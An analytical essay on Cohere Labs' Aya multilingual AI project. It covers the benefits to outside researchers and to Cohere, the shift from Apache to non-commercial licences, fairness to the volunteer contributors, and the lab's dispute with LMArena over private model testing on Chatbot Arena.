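Aya served both. Outside researchers got datasets, papers and models that few of them could have made alone, and Cohere got research methods, publicity and a way to reach possible customers. The project favoured Cohere more after Aya 101, when the lab stopped allowing commercial use of its new Aya models.

### What outsiders gained

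The data is probably Aya's most lasting contribution to open science, because its Apache licence lets anyone use it, even commercially. The lab also published test sets, including m-ArenaHard, for other developers to use.

Outside researchers have used the models too. Cohere Labs' download page for the larger Aya Expanse model showed 12,074 downloads in one month and listed 87 web apps on Hugging Face that used it. Downloads are a rough measure, since one automated program can account for many. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers to open-ended questions are, includes both sizes of Aya Expanse. The non-commercial licence allows academic work like this.

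In her March 2025 interview with Fortune, Hooker said that Aya had taken on a "critically underserved" problem and that "everyone else is scrambling to catch up". She also said that Aya had doubled the number of languages covered by generative AI. She later put the gain at 55 new languages, BetaKit reported. The two claims are consistent if earlier models covered about 46 of Aya 101's languages. She was presumably counting only models that follow instructions, since Google's base model mT5 already covered all 101.

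Hooker's claim to have been early is stronger when compared with companies than with other open-science groups. The BigScience Workshop brought together more than 1,000 people from 66 countries to develop BLOOM, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025). BLOOM, a multilingual model, came out in 2022, before Aya began.

Hooker also pointed to free access through WhatsApp, which she linked to the app's popularity in Africa. But the Aya models on WhatsApp covered only 23 languages, which didn't include Swahili, one of her examples of Aya's early coverage. The service could still help Africans who speak Arabic, English, French or Portuguese, though those languages had not been neglected.

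*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on promises they made to the US government. It calls Cohere's support for Aya "highly commendable" but awards no point for it under the promise to help meet society's greatest challenges, because multilingual AI doesn't closely resemble the challenges named in that promise.

### What Cohere gained

Cohere sells models that work in many languages and has developed Japanese models with Fujitsu and Korean ones with LG. It markets them as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a government or company can run and control itself. Hooker's argument that countries want AI in their own languages is also a good sales argument for them.

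The company's largest current model, Command A+, shows how closely the two fit. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) advertises 48 languages, up from 23 for Command A, and quotes a Fujitsu executive on using the model for sovereign AI. A new tokenizer handles text 20% more efficiently in Arabic, 18% in Japanese and 16% in Korean, which lowers the cost of running the model. The lab had worked on the same problem for Tiny Aya, released three months earlier, but Cohere doesn't say whether that work contributed.

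Europe is a growing part of this strategy. On 16 September 2026, Cohere announced a definitive agreement to combine with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. The combined company would keep Cohere's name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. The merger still needed final regulatory approval. Command A+ already supports all of the EU's official languages, and Cohere (2026) ties this selling point directly to European customers in its press release.

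Cohere also offered Aya itself alongside its products. Cohere's documentation describes Aya Expanse as "excelling in enterprise-scale tasks" and recommends it for customer support and data analysis. People could use it through Cohere's API or download it for research. To download it from Hugging Face, people must share their contact information and agree to receive emails about Cohere's "products and services", though they can unsubscribe. The lab's free research model therefore also gives Cohere a list of people interested in multilingual AI.

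Cohere also uses the lab's openness in its advertising. In a post on 4 December 2026, it contrasted its "open science" with "AI cartels" and with labs that "seem to lock away their tech". The post describes how Irem Ergun joined the lab's community as a volunteer four years earlier and later became an employee. Shivalika Singh, first author of the Aya dataset paper, made a similar move from the community to the lab's staff. Linåker and colleagues note that companies often support open-source software partly to improve their reputation and recruit developers, and Aya seems to have helped Cohere in both ways.

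None of this shows that Cohere funded Aya mainly for business reasons. There are no public figures on the sales or customers the project brought in.

### What the licences allowed

The licences are a better test than anyone's stated motives, because they determine who can make money from the models.

| Model | Release | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | February 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
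| Command R | March 2024 | CC BY-NC |
| Aya 23 | May 2024 | CC BY-NC |
| Aya Expanse | October 2024 | CC BY-NC |
| Aya Vision | March 2025 | CC BY-NC |
| Tiny Aya | February 2026 | CC BY-NC |
| Command A+ | May 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

Aya's licence changed when its base model changed. Once the lab was building on Command R, an Apache licence would have let competitors sell a version of a Cohere product. This is the most likely reason for the change, though neither Cohere nor the lab has confirmed it.

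Cohere's licence forbids uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". It also lets Cohere offer the same model on other terms, so the company can sell commercial rights to it. An addendum requires users to follow the lab's acceptable-use policy. The policy bars them from generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, including to train or benchmark products, according to the passage quoted in *Mark Your LLM* (2025), a paper on detecting the misuse of open models.

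Users objected to these terms when they first appeared on Command R. In *License*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user wrote that the model wasn't open source and asked for a more permissive licence such as Apache, and another suggested Apache or MIT. The lab replied that it had released the weights "specifically for non-commercial purposes" and had chosen a licence that people already knew. It mentioned Aya as a model with an Apache licence. Aya 101 did have one, but Aya 23 soon came out under the terms the users had complained about.

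VentureBeat raised the same problem when the lab released Aya Vision in March 2025. It found it unfortunate that the licence "limits its use for enterprises" and wrote that businesses might struggle to make much use of the model. It suggested they could still use it for internal research and for benchmarking before a commercial deployment. Even that could be risky, because the acceptable-use policy restricts synthetic data for commercial benchmarking.

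The European Open Source AI Index assesses how much of a model its developer has made public, not just the model's licence. In August 2025, its entry *Command-R* covered both Command R and the larger version of Aya 23. The index found the finished weights and the Aya Collection, but no training code, no documentation of the pretraining data and no base model from before fine-tuning. Since the entry treats the two models together, it doesn't show that Cohere trained Command R on Aya data. But the only training data the index could count as available came from the volunteers' project.

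Critics use the term "openwashing" for marketing a model as open source when its licence is restrictive. No known publication has accused Aya of this, and the charge would be hard to support from the lab's own download pages, which describe Aya Expanse and Tiny Aya as "open-weight" or "open weights" research releases and state the non-commercial terms. Some press coverage was less precise. VentureBeat praised Aya Vision's "open-source nature" in an article that also complained about its licence.

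### What Command A+ changed

In May 2026, Cohere released Command A+, which it called its most powerful language model yet, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Cohere promised "no licensing restrictions" in its press release. Competitors can therefore host the model, alter it and sell access to it, uses that the Aya licences prevent.

This weakens the argument that Cohere needed non-commercial terms to protect its products, at least by 2026. The company can still charge for running the model, for its Model Vault hosting service and for its agent system, North. In its documentation for Command A+, Cohere distinguishes the free weights from its own deployments, which customers use under commercial agreements. In 2024, however, Cohere may have depended more on selling access to models, and the restrictions may have made more commercial sense.

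Command A+ is also a reason not to treat a permissive licence as proof of a scientific purpose. Cohere said it opened the model mainly for sovereignty, so that customers could run it themselves without depending on a supplier. That is a commercial reason, even if researchers benefit too. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Command A+* lists the company and the lab as joint developers and the lab as the contact, so the lab now has a visible role in one of Cohere's main products.

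Tiny Aya now has stricter terms than Cohere's flagship model, Command A+, which companies can use commercially. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* requires users of the much smaller research model to tick a box agreeing to non-commercial use "ONLY" and refers anyone with commercial plans to Cohere's sales team. The restriction matters most for languages that Command A+ doesn't cover. Tiny Aya covers 70 languages and Command A+ covers 48, so at least 22 are available only in the more restricted model.

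There could be a business reason for this difference. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, so many users will pay someone to run it. Tiny Aya can run on a phone, which leaves Cohere less to charge for. But Cohere may also have just reused the licence from an older model. Tiny Aya's terms of use describe a "111 billion parameter model", which is the size of Command A, so somebody probably copied them from Command A's terms.

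### Was it fair to the volunteers?

Cohere For AI's *About Aya* (2023) asked volunteers to help build "an open-source language model" that researchers around the world could use. Aya 101 fit that description. Researchers can also use the later models, but the licences restrict commercial use, so these models aren't open source by the usual definition. For example, a Punjabi speaker who contributed to Aya can't sell a tutoring app based on Tiny Aya without Cohere's permission.

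The same volunteer can freely use the data, though, and so can Google, OpenAI or a local start-up. This is the best answer to the charge that Cohere took the volunteers' work for itself, but it is incomplete, because turning the data into a good model takes computing power that Cohere has and most volunteers don't.

Before Aya began, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warned in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participatory data projects might mainly benefit organisations with plenty of data and computing power, rather than speakers of neglected languages. Those organisations could gain money, control and legitimacy. The researchers also argued that participants should be able to object to decisions or veto them. Singh and colleagues reject the idea of data as a natural resource waiting to be exploited, and they cite this paper when they describe Aya as participatory research, so the project's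 leaders knew of the problem.

Of the three possible gains, legitimacy is the easiest to find, since Cohere still uses the lab's open science to promote itself. Cohere also had control, and there is no record that the volunteers had a vote on the later licences. Financial gain is harder to establish, since nothing shows that Cohere trained its commercial models on the volunteers' work.

*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) reports a survey of 81 people who work on languages with few digital resources. More than 67% said they had at least once not received proper credit for their work, and some were frustrated that projects had offered them company merchandise for months of labour. Aya gave its most active contributors clothing, but the survey withholds project names to protect respondents, so it isn't evidence about Aya. The paper recommends paying annotators and offering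 co-authorship to those who contribute substantially. Aya did not pay its volunteers, though several became co-authors.

The contributors who have written publicly about Aya were mostly positive. In *An inspiring open science journey to remember* (2024), the ambassador for Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, praised the community's "positivity and hope". Most of the machine-translated Sinhala prompts made little sense at first, but volunteers gradually corrected them. In *A Human-Powered Approach to Punjabi Language Preservation in AI*, the Punjabi ambassador bhavdeep98 described joining six months late out of a "deep sense of responsibility". Getting permission from his employer, Amazon's cloud business AWS, took another month.

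Two enthusiastic ambassadors can't represent nearly 3,000 people, and contributors who lost interest were less likely to write about it. Aya 23 covered neither Punjabi nor Sinhala, and only Punjabi returned in Tiny Aya. For Sinhala speakers, that omission is a bigger problem than the non-commercial licence.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The lab has itself criticised companies for profiting from unpaid contributions to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena. People compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) complained in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that commercial companies appeared to be the main beneficiaries of this "free human feedback". Critics could say something similar about Aya, except that Aya published its contributors' data for everyone.

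The dispute began after the Aya team submitted Aya Expanse to Chatbot Arena in October 2024 and noticed that the site seemed to show it to users less often than proprietary models. The team asked the organisers about this in November and learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model and could then release the one with the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

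Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits N versions, and the Arena estimates a score for each from a limited number of votes. The company then keeps the highest:

best score = max(score₁, score₂, …, scoreₙ)

Each estimate is partly luck, so the highest of several will, on average, exceed a single submission's score. To test this, the team secretly entered two identical copies of the smaller Aya Vision model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

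LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. This is correct, but a company that picks the higher score still benefits from that error. LMArena objected more convincingly to the size of the effect, which it put at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and said would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' much larger estimates came from a simulation and are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

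LMArena also objected to the finding that training on Arena data could raise a model's success rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The team had measured this on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge, not on the Arena itself. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to m-ArenaHard, the translated version that the lab and Cohere use to promote their own models.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) called the work "quite a salty paper" but was also disappointed that LMArena's first replies didn't address companies' ability to choose their best score. BetaKit reported that AI researchers mostly applauded the paper, with some backlash. LMArena has since promised to mark some scores as provisional and to state more clearly which models it has retired.

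Cohere had a direct interest in the outcome. Its Command models competed in the ranking alongside Aya, and the paper's proposals would have helped companies that, like Cohere, released open weights and tested few versions. LMArena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues acknowledge four private submissions between January and March, but say that these were experiments for the paper and that Cohere had made none before.

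Seven of the paper's 13 authors came from the lab and one from Cohere, which also supplied some of the private data. The other five worked at universities or other outside institutions, and the paper discloses Cohere's own submissions to Chatbot Arena. The outside authors and the disclosure are good reasons to take its criticism of Chatbot Arena seriously, but they are weak evidence of the lab's independence. The findings were most damaging to Cohere's competitors, so the paper can't show whether the lab was free to publish something equally damaging about Cohere.
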